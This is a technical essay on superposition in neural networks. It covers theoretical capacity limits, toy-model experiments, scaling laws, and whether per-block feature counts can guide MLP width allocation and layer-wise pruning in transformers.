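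For a fixed number of active features, this takes a width of about √n when the inputs are in superposition, ignoring logarithms and the error tolerance. If every input feature has its own dimension, the width grows only as the eighth power of log n, but Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is already about 25 billion for a million features.

Errors build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues therefore add error-correcting layers, and state that a network of width m can then imitate a circuit of width about m^1.5 through many layers. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this as a proof sketch that allows failure on a negligible fraction of inputs.

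Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of q ANDs, in any order, depending only on how its weights are set. The same q ANDs can come in q! different orders. Each order is a different function and needs different weights, and b bits of weights allow at most 2^b settings. The weights must therefore contain at least

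log₂(q!) ≈ q log₂ q − 1.44q

bits, or about 18.5 million for a million ANDs. A network with a fixed number of m × m matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has a total number of bits proportional to m². It can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/log m ANDs. This applies to any activation function, and a bound of the same order holds even if the network is wrong on a constant fraction of a chosen set of inputs, as long as that fraction is below half. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven minimum is lower, at roughly q bits when errors are allowed.

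This limit applies only when each computation is a separate choice. It doesn't apply to the network for all pairs, which computes about n²/2 ANDs, on the order of m⁴, with a width m of about √n. "Every pair" is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The number of functions one can read from a layer can therefore be far larger than the number of things the layer has learned.

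Shi and colleagues give a more extreme example from Hänni and colleagues, in which suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise AND readable. Finding an AND in a trained block with a probe is therefore not evidence that the model uses it.

Adler and Shavit also built networks with about √q log q neurons, close to their own limit. For ANDs whose inputs each feed only a few outputs, they reserve a random set of neurons, called a channel, for each AND and send both of its inputs there. Averaging over the channel reduces the noise from overlapping channels. They report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way. However, the construction assumes at most two active inputs. Extending it to v active inputs multiplies the width by a factor on the order of v·2^v·log n, and for ten active inputs v·2^v alone is 10,240.

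### Why the number of weights sets the limit

ANDs are very simple computations. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) replaced them with circuits, meaning small neural networks with no restriction on what each one computes. Suppose a large network has D dimensions in its residual stream and H neurons per MLP, each circuit needs d dimensions and h neurons, and only k circuits are active on any input. If each circuit had its own neurons, H/h circuits would fit. If circuits share neurons, about HD/(khd) can fit, up to a logarithmic factor.

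If the circuits are unrelated, the large network's weights have to specify every one of them, so the weights must contain at least as many bits as the circuits' shortest descriptions combined. Sharing neurons between circuits does not reduce this total, and adding neurons helps only because it adds weights.

The other half is about interference, and explains why a network can get beyond H/h. Each circuit reads from its own random d-dimensional part of the stream. These parts overlap slightly, so an active circuit leaks about d/D of its squared size into the input of any other circuit, and k active circuits leak about kd/D. Each neuron of the large network stands in for about Th/H circuit neurons, and the input weights of each of these pick up the leakage. If the leaks are independent, their squares add up to about

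(Th/H) × (kd/D) = kThd/(HD)

The noise stays small only if Thd is well below HD/k. Thd is the total number of weights in all the circuits' input matrices for one layer, and HD is the number in the large network's corresponding matrix. The logarithmic factor arises because the network copies each circuit neuron to several of its own neurons, so that a few misfires have little effect on the average.

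The original post now carries a correction because the noise in its construction grew too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a repaired construction for deep MLPs without a residual stream. Such a network with layers of width D can hold up to about D²/(k²d²) circuits of width d, again leaving out logarithmic factors, if every circuit has to be accurate on every input. If only the average error has to be small, the limit is about D²/(kd²). The main conclusion still holds, since the number of circuits grows with the number of weights.

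The repair also revealed a source of noise that storage doesn't have. When a circuit is inactive, its activations are zero, but its weights can still pick up small errors and pass them on, so all T circuits can add noise, not only the k active ones. The construction therefore requires inactive circuits to suppress small inputs. Since these passed-on errors first appear in the second layer, experiments on one-layer networks can't show whether networks learn to control them during training.

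*Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework with hand-written weights for circuits that rotate pairs of numbers. According to a comment on the post, the updated framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. Here T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit, and D is the width of the layer. Giving each circuit its own neurons would allow D/d circuits, so sharing neurons is better only if 0.004(D/d)² exceeds D/d, which means that the layer must be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. For circuits of width 4, sharing would gain nothing in a layer of 1,000 neurons but would fit ten times as many circuits in a layer of 10,000. A better construction might lower the threshold of 250.

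### Whether trained networks do this

All these constructions show what weights could do, but training might never produce such weights. In 2025, Braun and co-authors introduced compressed computation, a toy model in which training seemed to produce them. The model receives 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1, places them along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and has one MLP with only 50 neurons. It has to output x + ReLU(x) for each feature x. The residual connection supplies the x, so the MLP apparently has to compute 100 ReLU functions.

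A naive solution would compute 50 of the 100 features perfectly and ignore the rest. Each ignored feature has an expected squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained model did better than this when features were sparse.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The random directions are not exactly at right angles, so the residual connection returns WᵀWx instead of x, where W is the matrix of directions. The MLP has to make up the difference, and its real target is

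ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − WᵀW

Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so Mx mixes roughly 3% of every other active feature, with either sign, into each target. When Bhagat and colleagues removed this mixing, the model no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. A model trained with mixing also fell back to the naive loss as soon as they fine-tuned it without mixing. The model's advantage over the naive solution grew with the strength of the mixing, up to a point. The neurons mainly read and wrote along the 50 or so directions in which the mixing was strongest.

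This is good evidence that the advantage depended on the mixing. The mechanism is less certain, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone reproduced the pattern but not the full improvement. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, later got a more positive result from a version of the same design with a different loss. They removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing. The network again learned half the functions and ignored the others when trained on squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Compared with squared error, the fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. Ten errors of 0.4 give a larger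 total loss than one error of 1 when squared (1.6 against 1), but a much smaller one when raised to the fourth power (0.26 against 1). Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect.

The trained network gives each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations of one feature onto another feature's neurons, the second feature's output was always the strongest. They also described the network using only its list of codes and three numbers, and this simplified version had a loss 1.13 times that of the original. The naive solution's loss was about 28 times as high. The network's outputs are consistently too small, which limits the leakage into inactive features.

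I find the case for computation in superposition convincing for this network, but we can learn little from it about the limits. The network has 10,000 weights for 100 very simple functions, so it is far from the limit set by the number of parameters.

It also has only one layer, so errors never build up across layers. Language models train on neither of these losses, and nobody has established which of the two solutions their loss favours.

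Two other results bear on this indirectly. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model trained to compute every AND, whereas most of the designed constructions use a small set of neurons for each computation. That model had few neurons but plenty of parameters, so it didn't approach the theoretical limits either. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported evidence from perturbation experiments that large language models correct errors in specific features. Deep computation in superposition would need this kind of error correction.

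### Limits for an attention matrix and an MLP sublayer

The 67-million-parameter model from the start shows the wide gap between what theory rules out and what it can guarantee. Each of its attention matrices has 768 × 768 weights, or about 590,000. A matrix alone is linear, so it can't compute an AND, but it can read features along one set of directions and write them along another. Adler and Shavit analyse a similar task, in which a network rearranges n features into whatever order its weights specify.

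By the counting argument, one such matrix could rearrange at most about 80,000 features if each weight holds 2 usable bits, and 540,000 if each holds 16. Adler and Shavit's network for the task needs a width proportional to √n log n for n features, with a constant they don't state. A width of 768 would be enough for about 7,400 features if the constant were 1, but only about 200, fewer than the number of dimensions, if it were 10. Their network also uses ReLU steps to remove noise, which an attention matrix doesn't have.

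The heads impose a tighter limit on attention patterns. The Q and K matrices of one head are each 128 × 768, and without position encodings the match between two tokens depends on these matrices only through their product. The product has rank at most 128, so only 180,224 numbers can vary independently, although the two matrices have 196,608 weights. A head can compare more than 128 features, but only with interference between them.

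For the 4.7 million weights of the MLP sublayer, the counting argument allows at most 540,000 ANDs in any order at 2 bits per weight and 3.7 million at 16 bits. Suppose each circuit needs four neurons and four dimensions of the residual stream, and 50 circuits are active at once. Bushnaq and Mendel's formula then gives a limit of about 2,900 circuits without the logarithmic factor and 370 with it. If circuits shared no neurons, the 3,072 neurons would be enough for 768. A sublayer with 1,000 of these circuits would be at about a third of the first limit and nearly three times the second.

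Better constants alone would not turn such estimates into a percentage for a trained block. Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, whereas a trained model performs only one. They suggest a way to extend the bound to language models, but this would require proving that training on differently shuffled versions of the same text produces substantially different functions. Nobody has measured how many circuits are active at once in a block or how much noise they tolerate. The storage limit also applies to the residual stream, which all the blocks share, so no block has its own limit there.

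Two blocks of the same shape are easier to compare, because the unknown constants are the same for both. But their limits can still differ if they have different numbers of circuits active on each token. Under the formula in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, doubling that number cuts the total number of circuits a block can hold to a quarter, so the block with fewer circuits could be closer to its limit.

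## Whether more superposition means a block is too small

Comparing a block with its theoretical limit would show how full it is, but a designer wants to know where extra parameters would lower the loss most. The amount of superposition can be a misleading guide to this, both for blocks with a lot of it and for blocks with little. Adding parameters to the block with the most superposition assumes that the more features share a block's dimensions, the more extra dimensions would lower the loss.

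### Two readings of each count

A block with many features per dimension may be too small, in which case interference damages its output and more dimensions would help. But it may also be large enough, because features that are rarely active can share dimensions with almost no interference. A block full of such features can have many per dimension and still make small errors, so it has little need for more dimensions.

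A low count is just as ambiguous, because it can occur both in a network with plenty of spare dimensions and in one that would fail if narrowed further. The sequence-reversal transformers of Bereska and colleagues started with about 0.3 effective features per dimension. Narrowing them raised this to one, which is still not superposition, and narrowing them further made them fail.

### The marginal value of a dimension

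Whether a block is under-parameterised depends on its marginal value, the amount by which the loss would fall if the block were slightly larger. For a layer with m dimensions and a loss L, this is

λ = −∂L/∂m

In the capacity analysis of Scherlis and colleagues, when the loss is at its lowest, extra capacity has the same value for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension, and λ is that value.

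The same reasoning applies to blocks that share a fixed number of parameters. If an extra dimension requires c parameters, each added parameter lowers the loss by λ/c. If one block has a higher λ/c than another, moving a few parameters to it from the other block lowers the loss, so λ/c is equal in all blocks at the best allocation. This is only approximate for a real model, because blocks can compensate for one another, in which case their contributions to the loss don't simply add.

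The number of features doesn't appear in this condition, so two blocks could have the same λ/c even if one had ten times as many features per dimension. Adding features to a block usually raises its λ if nothing else changes, which is why the hope is reasonable at all. But blocks at different depths represent different features, which may differ in how often they are active and how much they matter.

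### A two-block example

Suppose blocks A and B have the same shape, with 100 dimensions each. Their features are independent, equal to 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and errors count equally in both blocks. When two features share a dimension, they point in opposite directions. As in the smallest toy model, such a pair has an expected loss of 2p² if each of its features is active with probability p. Block A has 200 features, two on each dimension. Block B has 150 features, of which 50 have their own dimension and 100 share the other 50 in pairs.

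| | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 2 | 1.5 |
| Probability that a feature is active | 1% | 10% |
| Cost of one pair | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Total loss due to interference | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Saving from one more dimension | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

An extra dimension lets a block separate one pair of overlapping features, which removes the loss caused by their overlap. This reduces the loss 100 times as much in block B as in block A, although A has more superposition. If errors in A's features were 200 times as important, the extra dimension would reduce A's loss by 0.04, compared with 0.02 for B, even though the amount of superposition in each block would be the same.

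A block with no superposition can gain even more from an extra dimension. Suppose block C also has 100 dimensions, but has to represent 150 features that are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fifty of these features have an importance of 0.9 and the rest have an importance of 1. The block does best by keeping the 100 more important features and ignoring the others, as the networks of Elhage and colleagues did with dense features. Guessing the average of an ignored feature adds 0.9 × 1/12 = 0.075 to the loss, since 1/12 is the variance of its value. One more dimension would let the block represent that feature, which removes this loss. The blocks should therefore be enlarged in the order C, B, A, the reverse of their ranking by superposition.

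Real blocks may differ much less in sparsity and importance than these three. If the differences are small, the count could still rank most blocks correctly.

### Superposition and scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how superposition changes the benefit of width, using a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights during training. Strong weight decay made the networks represent about as many features as they had dimensions. A reversed version, which pushed every feature direction towards length 1, made them represent nearly all the features.

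When features were sparse, the networks with more superposition had much lower losses than others with the same data and number of dimensions. The extra superposition therefore came from using the dimensions better, not from a greater shortage of them.

Extra width also reduced the loss for different reasons in the two cases. Without superposition, the loss came from the ignored features and was roughly proportional to the sum of their frequencies. An extra dimension therefore reduced the loss by about as much as the most frequent ignored feature had contributed, as in block C. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). With strong superposition, the loss came from overlaps between directions. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, and the loss also fell roughly as 1/m. In networks with 10,240 features, the fitted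 exponents were between 0.89 and 1.01 for three quite different frequency distributions. In smaller networks, the exponent rose above 1 when a few features were much more frequent than the rest.

At α = 1.2, doubling the width should cut the loss by about 13% without superposition and by half with it. These are percentages of different losses, so by themselves they don't show that superposed blocks gain most from width. If the loss without superposition is more than about four times as high, the 13% cut is the larger absolute reduction.

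Liu and colleagues then tested the prediction on four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and the token's row in the language-model head as that feature's direction. The head is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every next token. Every row had a nonzero length and there were far more tokens than dimensions, so they concluded that the models were in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line.

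They also measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

with the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width then leaves about 53% of the part of the loss that depends on model size. Published results for the Chinchilla models, another series of language models, imply a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

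This is good evidence that loss falls roughly as one over width in whole models, but weaker evidence that superposition is the cause, because the wider models are also deeper. The number of parameters in these families grows as about the 2.5th power of width, and width alone would give at most about the square. Liu and colleagues accept that part of the loss should come from the transformer layers and depend on depth. They argue that this part and the part that depends on width should be similar in size in a well-proportioned model, so the total could still fall as one over width.

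We can also learn little about individual blocks from the fit. As Shi and colleagues point out, Liu and colleagues didn't measure the intermediate layers. A language-model head has to score every token, so it nearly always has more directions than dimensions. A block can ignore a feature, so it doesn't have to represent more features than there are dimensions. Also, m is the width of the residual stream, which one can't increase for a single block.

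Under the scaling law, more superposition does go with a larger gain from width when two models represent the same tokens and the tokens are equally frequent in both. If the loss depends on C/m, where m is the width, one more dimension lowers the loss by about C/m², which is 28 times as much at a width of 768 as at 4,096. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the narrower model has about 65 tokens per dimension and the wider one about 12. Calling both models strongly superposed would hide this difference.

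### Adversarial training

Some experiments change the demands on a network and measure how the count changes. In adversarial training, a network learns from inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to these changes, because an attacker can activate many overlapping features whose interference adds up. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

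Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using their entropy-based count. They trained small networks to distinguish 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes of handwritten digits or clothing. The fully connected networks had 8 to 512 hidden units, and the convolutional ones had 8 to 64 filters. They also trained ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, at several widths on small colour photographs. They fitted a separate SAE with four latents per neuron to each layer, and measured how the effective count changed as the attacks used in training grew stronger.

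The feature count rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. It also depended on width. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with only 8 units or filters lost features however many classes they had to distinguish, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call these two regimes scarcity, where the network lacks room and keeps fewer features, and abundance, where it has room and adds features that help it resist attacks.

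If this explanation is right, a rising count can mean that a layer has room and a falling count can mean that it is short of room, which is the opposite of the simple reading. But the experiment tracked changes in the count and didn't compare different blocks. Bereska and colleagues report the changes relative to each network's original count, so a doubling doesn't show that a layer went above one feature per neuron. They also didn't measure how much widening a particular layer would reduce the loss.

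ResNet-18 is more relevant to blocks, because its layers responded in opposite ways to the same training. Early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deepest ones gained up to four times their original number. An average over the whole network would hide this difference. At a quarter of the normal width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network prunes the simple features of early layers because attacks can easily exploit them. The deepest layers also have eight times as many channels as the first group, so extra room could partly explain the difference.

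Some of the results don't fit the two regimes neatly. With three classes, the count often rose under moderate attacks and fell below its original value under stronger ones. Fully connected networks with two classes sometimes had lower counts than those with three. The statistical evidence was also weaker for fully connected networks (p ≈ 0.09) than for convolutional ones (p < 0.02), and Bereska and colleagues can't explain why.

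### Dropout

Dropout switches off some of a network's neurons, so the network can't rely on any single one. Bereska and colleagues applied dropout rates from 0% to 90% to networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on their parity task. As dropout increased, the effective feature count fell steadily, by up to 50%, and accuracy fell too. The feature count dropped sharply in narrow networks and less in wider ones.

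Their explanation is that the network stores each feature on several neurons. With a dropout rate of 50%, a feature on one neuron is missing half the time, but a feature copied onto three neurons is missing only 12.5% of the time. At three neurons per feature, 64 neurons can hold only 21 features if the features don't share neurons. Dropout in effect makes the layer smaller, and the network stops storing its less useful features.

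During training, copies of the 21 features fill the layer's 64 neurons, so the layer has no spare room despite the low count. Widening it might let the network keep more features. Dropout is normally off after training, so some copies might be removable from the finished network. The layer could therefore be too small to train well and larger than it needs to be afterwards.

### Polysemantic neurons that arise by chance

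Neurons can also become more polysemantic without the network representing more features. According to Bereska and colleagues, Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic because it spreads each feature over several of them. In the parity experiment, dropout reduced the number of features.

Polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, as in the networks of Lecomte and co-authors that Shi and colleagues describe. The random initial weights link each feature slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others, and training strengthens that link, so two features can end up on the same neuron.

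Such collisions should be common even in wide layers. If each of 768 features is assigned to one of 3,072 neurons at random, each of the 294,528 pairs of features has a 1 in 3,072 chance of colliding. We would expect about 96 pairs to share a neuron, although at least 2,304 neurons remain unused. Adding neurons would make collisions rarer, but the layer already has enough for every feature to have its own.

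This case undermines conclusions drawn from polysemantic neurons more than those drawn from the effective count. With 768 features in 3,072 neurons, an accurate count would be at most 0.25 features per neuron, however many neurons were polysemantic.

There is also some evidence that polysemanticity predicts the benefit of more neurons. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and co-authors (2026) split neurons into several neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. This made the networks less polysemantic and more accurate on tasks with logical formulas, and the gains were largest where the polysemantic load was highest. The result supports the simple reading for these tasks, but it only shows that spreading the same number of weights over more neurons helps. It doesn't test whether adding parameters would.

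### Stored examples instead of features

A count also doesn't show whether the items a network stores are useful on new data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on limited sets of examples. Each example had 10,000 features, of which about ten were active on average, and the network had only two dimensions.

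With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the training examples, plotted in the same two dimensions, formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was storing examples in superposition and had not learned the features they were made of. Henighan and colleagues measured this by applying the capacity formula to the examples' positions instead of the feature directions. Each of the T examples had 2/T of a dimension, as expected for a regular polygon in a plane. With large training sets, the network represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

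A large enough SAE could give every stored example its own latent. Thirty examples stored in two dimensions would then count as 15 features per dimension, while the pentagon of real features gives only 2.5, so the network that had learned less about the data would have the higher count.

Extra width doesn't necessarily help such a network on new data. Between the two regimes, the loss on new examples rose before it fell again as the training set grew, a pattern known as double descent. When Henighan and colleagues also varied the width, they found that wider networks did worse on new data at some training-set sizes. A network with a high count may therefore need more data rather than more dimensions.

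Adam Jermyn, who replicated the work, found that networks started to learn features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. Changing the strength of weight decay didn't move this threshold. The threshold is imprecise, though, because the original networks started learning features at about 5,000 examples and his at about 20,000, or about 5 and 20 appearances per feature.

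Jermyn also repeated some examples within a large training set. In a set of 30,000, one example that appeared five times took the place of one of the five features. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and none of the features. In every case the network stored five items in two dimensions, whether they were general features or memorised examples.

Large language models train on far more text, but some passages occur many times. A block that stores such passages could have a high count, and widening it might mainly let the model memorise more of them. However, Henighan and colleagues studied very small networks and leave open whether their account of memorisation applies to real models. In a network with 512 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, a few examples took up nearly 100 times the typical share of a dimension. These tended to be oddly written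 digits, which suggests that the network memorised them but doesn't prove it.

### What to measure beside the count

A rough formula shows what else matters. Suppose a block has n features in m dimensions, with k of them active on an average token and a mean squared strength of s². If the directions are close to random, their squared overlaps average 1/m. A linear readout of any one feature then picks up interference with a mean square of about ks²/m. If a squared error in one feature raises the model's loss by I, the total loss due to interference is about

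L_int = I · n · k · s²/m

and one more dimension saves about L_int/m. The number of features is only one factor in this product. With the other factors equal, a block with 5,000 features and 60 active at once gains 50% more from an extra dimension than a block with 10,000 features and 20 active at once.

Liu and colleagues found some support for the factor k. In toy networks with a fixed degree of superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to the average number of active features, which they varied between 1 and about 7.5. The dependence can be steeper when a nonlinear function removes most of the interference on inactive features, as in the paired example, where the loss grows with the square of the probability that a feature is active.

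To compare blocks, researchers would therefore need to know how many features are active at once in each block (k) and how often overlapping features are active together. They can estimate k from the average number of active latents in an SAE, provided that reconstruction is equally good in every block and the SAE's settings don't fix the number in advance. Measuring a feature's importance requires an intervention, such as disturbing that feature alone and recording how much the model's loss rises.

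They also need to know how much of the overlap is harmful. Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Prieto and co-authors in which features that tend to occur together have overlapping directions and help reconstruct one another. Squared overlaps overstate the damage in those cases.

The loss due to interference is the most useful of these quantities because it combines the others. One could estimate it by adding random noise to a block's features, with a variance equal to a small fraction of the estimated interference, and measuring how much the loss rises. Under the rough formula, a block about 9% narrower would have 10% more interference variance. But random noise lacks the structure of real interference, and the test misses features that the block ignores. Block C has no interference, so its estimate would be zero even though it has the most to gain from another dimension.

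## Whether superposition can guide model design and compression

Even a complete superposition profile of every block would help an engineer only if it led to better decisions than the rules engineers already use. Most of those rules treat every block alike, follow a fixed curve over depth, or rely on a quick measurement of weights, activations or gradients rather than a count of features.

### What unequal treatment could gain

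Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, use a simple model of how to divide neurons between MLP sublayers. They suppose that the error of block i falls with its width wᵢ as Cᵢ/wᵢ^a, where Cᵢ describes how hard the block's function is to approximate. If each unit of error raises the loss by sᵢ, the total extra loss is

Σᵢ sᵢCᵢ / wᵢ^a

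If the total number of neurons is fixed and a is the same in every block, this is lowest when wᵢ is proportional to (sᵢCᵢ)^(1/(a+1)). At that point, an additional neuron has the same value in every block.

In this example, a = 1 and two blocks, A and B, share 3,000 neurons. The table gives the extra loss in thousandths, first with sC = 4 for A and sC = 1 for B, then with sC = 1 for both.

| Neurons in A and B | A needs more | Equal needs |
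|---|---|---|
| 1,500 and 1,500 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 4.50 | 1.50 |

When A needs more, the best split lowers the extra loss by 10%, but the reverse split raises it by 35%. When the needs are equal, an uneven split raises it by 12.5%, whichever block gets more. A profile unrelated to the blocks' needs is therefore worse than no profile, and one that ranks them backwards can raise the extra loss by more than a correct one lowers it.

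### Compressing some layers more than others

Wanda, a common pruning method, scores each weight by its size times the size of the activations it multiplies, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. OWL (2024) extended Wanda by removing a smaller share of weights from layers with more outliers, meaning activations far larger than the rest. AlphaPruning uses only the weight matrices. It relies on heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory that better-trained matrices tend to have a longer tail of large singular values, and removes fewer weights from layers with longer tails.

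Several later methods protect the early layers. Baroian and Notebomer (2025) report in *Crown, Frame, Reverse* that *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) proves that errors from pruning early layers build up through the rest of the network. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses gradients to estimate how much a small error in each layer's output would change the loss. It finds that this sensitivity falls with depth, so it prunes deeper layers harder. The sensitivity may fall partly because the residual stream grows, since an error of a fixed size matters less in a vector with a larger norm.

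*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares such rules with pruning all layers equally. It removes 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, using three allocations: equal pruning across layers, more pruning in early layers, and more pruning in deep layers. Pruning the early layers more was always a poor choice. The better of the other two depended on whether the test used common-sense questions or maths problems, so equal pruning was still hard to beat. The best allocation was also different for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model of about the same size, so a profile from one kind of model may not suit another.

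Precision is harder to distribute, because the number of bits per weight is normally a whole number. Each extra bit cuts the squared rounding error to about a quarter. For two blocks of the same size, A and B, moving one bit per weight from B to A lowers the total damage only if errors in A do more than four times as much damage as equal errors in B. A superposition profile would change the decision only if it showed differences that large.

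All these rules score layers separately, but the damage from different layers doesn't simply add up. When Mudarisov and his co-authors disturbed several MLPs at once, the sum of the separate increases in loss explained about 72% of the variation in the joint increase. *Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) reports stronger evidence from the search method EvoPress, which found compressed models that performed worse than others even though their layer errors had a smaller sum.

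For this reason, some engineers search over whole models instead of ranking layers. *AutoCompress* (2026) searches for the model's overall dimensions and the size and shape of each layer at the same time, under limits on speed, memory or number of parameters. It estimates time and memory from measurements in the software that will run the model. In one case study, it reduces a model from 120 billion to 74 billion parameters. A superposition count might give such a search a good starting point, but it does not measure how long a block takes to run.

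### Training models with unequal blocks

NVIDIA's Puzzle-derived models also have blocks of different sizes. So does OpenELM (2024), a family of language models whose attention and MLP sublayers grow steadily with depth. OpenELM's developers reported that it outperformed similar models trained on twice as much data, and they credited much of the gain to this layer-wise scaling, but they didn't test the scaling separately from their other changes.

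Baroian and Notebomer varied block size in models with about 180 million parameters and 18 blocks, trained on 5 billion tokens. They tried blocks that grow with depth, with and without a full-size first block, blocks that shrink, and blocks that are largest in the middle. All four shapes had a perplexity between 5.06 and 5.21, compared with 5.40 for a uniform model. They conclude that uneven blocks are better than uniform ones and that the exact shape matters little. The growing and shrinking shapes had almost the same perplexity, about 5.09. If opposite shapes really do equally well, a superposition profile has no difference between them to predict.

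However, a uniform model with 12 larger blocks and about as many parameters reached 4.96, better than any of the uneven models. The 18-block uniform model may just have been a weak baseline, because its MLPs were 2.5 times the width of the residual stream instead of the usual 4 times, and its attention was three quarters of the usual width. Each uneven shape also had only one training run.

In *Tapered Language Models*, Bayat, Behrouz and Courville (2026) changed only the width of the MLPs and kept the total parameter count the same. They divided the blocks of a 440-million-parameter model into three equal groups, then widened the MLPs in one group and narrowed them in the others. Perplexity was 16.28 in the uniform model, 15.96 with wide early MLPs, 16.61 with wide middle ones and 17.29 with wide late ones. Compared with the uniform model, widening the early MLPs lowered the loss by 0.02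 and widening the late ones raised it by 0.06, the same asymmetry as in the two-block example.

They then replaced the three groups with smooth curves. The best was a cosine taper, in which MLP width falls from 1.5 times the uniform width in the first block to 0.5 times in the last:

w(l) = w_end + ½(w_start − w_end)(1 + cos(πl/(L − 1)))

where l is the number of the block, counted from 0, and L is the number of blocks. Perplexity fell to 14.44, a drop in loss of 0.12.

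This result is surprisingly sensitive to the shape of the curve. A straight line between the same two widths never differs from the cosine by more than about 11% of the uniform width, yet it reached only 15.96. A steeper S-shaped curve reached 16.12. The cosine lies between these two curves at every depth but did much better than either. I would want repeated runs before believing that the shape alone explains this.

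The gains were smaller in larger models, though those models were tested on different text. For an ordinary transformer, the taper reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 21.86 to 21.42 at 760 million parameters and from 17.39 to 17.17 at 1.3 billion. These are drops in loss of about 0.02 and 0.01. Across four architectures and both sizes, the taper improved Wikipedia perplexity in seven of eight comparisons and average benchmark accuracy in all eight. So the direction of the effect seems more reliable than the size of the gain measured at 440 million parameters.

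### Setting widths from measured activations

Mudarisov and his co-authors tested whether measurements from an existing model could improve on a fixed taper. They measured how much each MLP's update changed the set of residual-stream vectors, and called this amount geometric work. One version of the measure compares the distances between tokens before and after the update, and another compares the loops the vectors form.

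They first scaled all the vectors to the same length, since otherwise both versions mainly followed the growth of the residual stream. After scaling, the work in seven language models was mostly highest in the early blocks and fell through the middle, sometimes rising slightly near the end. They used the work as an estimate of C in the allocation formula, set s to 1 in every block, and trained new models with the resulting widths.

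At 440 million parameters, with five runs per design, the average loss was 3.449 for uniform widths and 3.446 for a cosine taper. This gain of 0.003 is about a fortieth of what Bayat and colleagues found at the same size with different data and training. Widths based on loops gave 3.430, and widths based on distances gave 3.433. A deliberately poor allocation gave 3.515, but its results varied much more between runs, so a few bad runs may account for part of the difference.

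This is weak evidence that a measurement can do better than a fixed curve. The paper doesn't report how much the paired differences varied between runs, and the best gain, 0.019, is smaller than the standard deviation of the losses themselves. The researchers also didn't vary the width of individual MLPs, which would have shown directly whether geometric work predicts the need for neurons.

A superposition profile could replace geometric work in the same formula. In Pythia-70M, the effective feature count is highest in the second of six MLPs, so the profile would probably favour early blocks too. To be useful, it would have to work better than simply making the early MLPs wider.

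### Changing the width of whole blocks

Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) varied the width of whole blocks, including attention, in *Variable-Width Transformers*. A narrow block reads and writes only some of the numbers in the residual stream, and the rest pass through unchanged. At 500 million parameters, models that were wide at both ends and narrow in the middle did better than models that widened with depth, narrowed with depth, or were widest in the middle. The researchers had expected models that were widest in the middle to do best, because other work associates the middle of a network with meaning.

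They placed the waist three quarters of the way through the model and made it 30% as wide as a uniform block. At 2 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.751 to 2.726. Their fitted scaling curves suggest that this design could match the uniform model's loss with 22% less training compute, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

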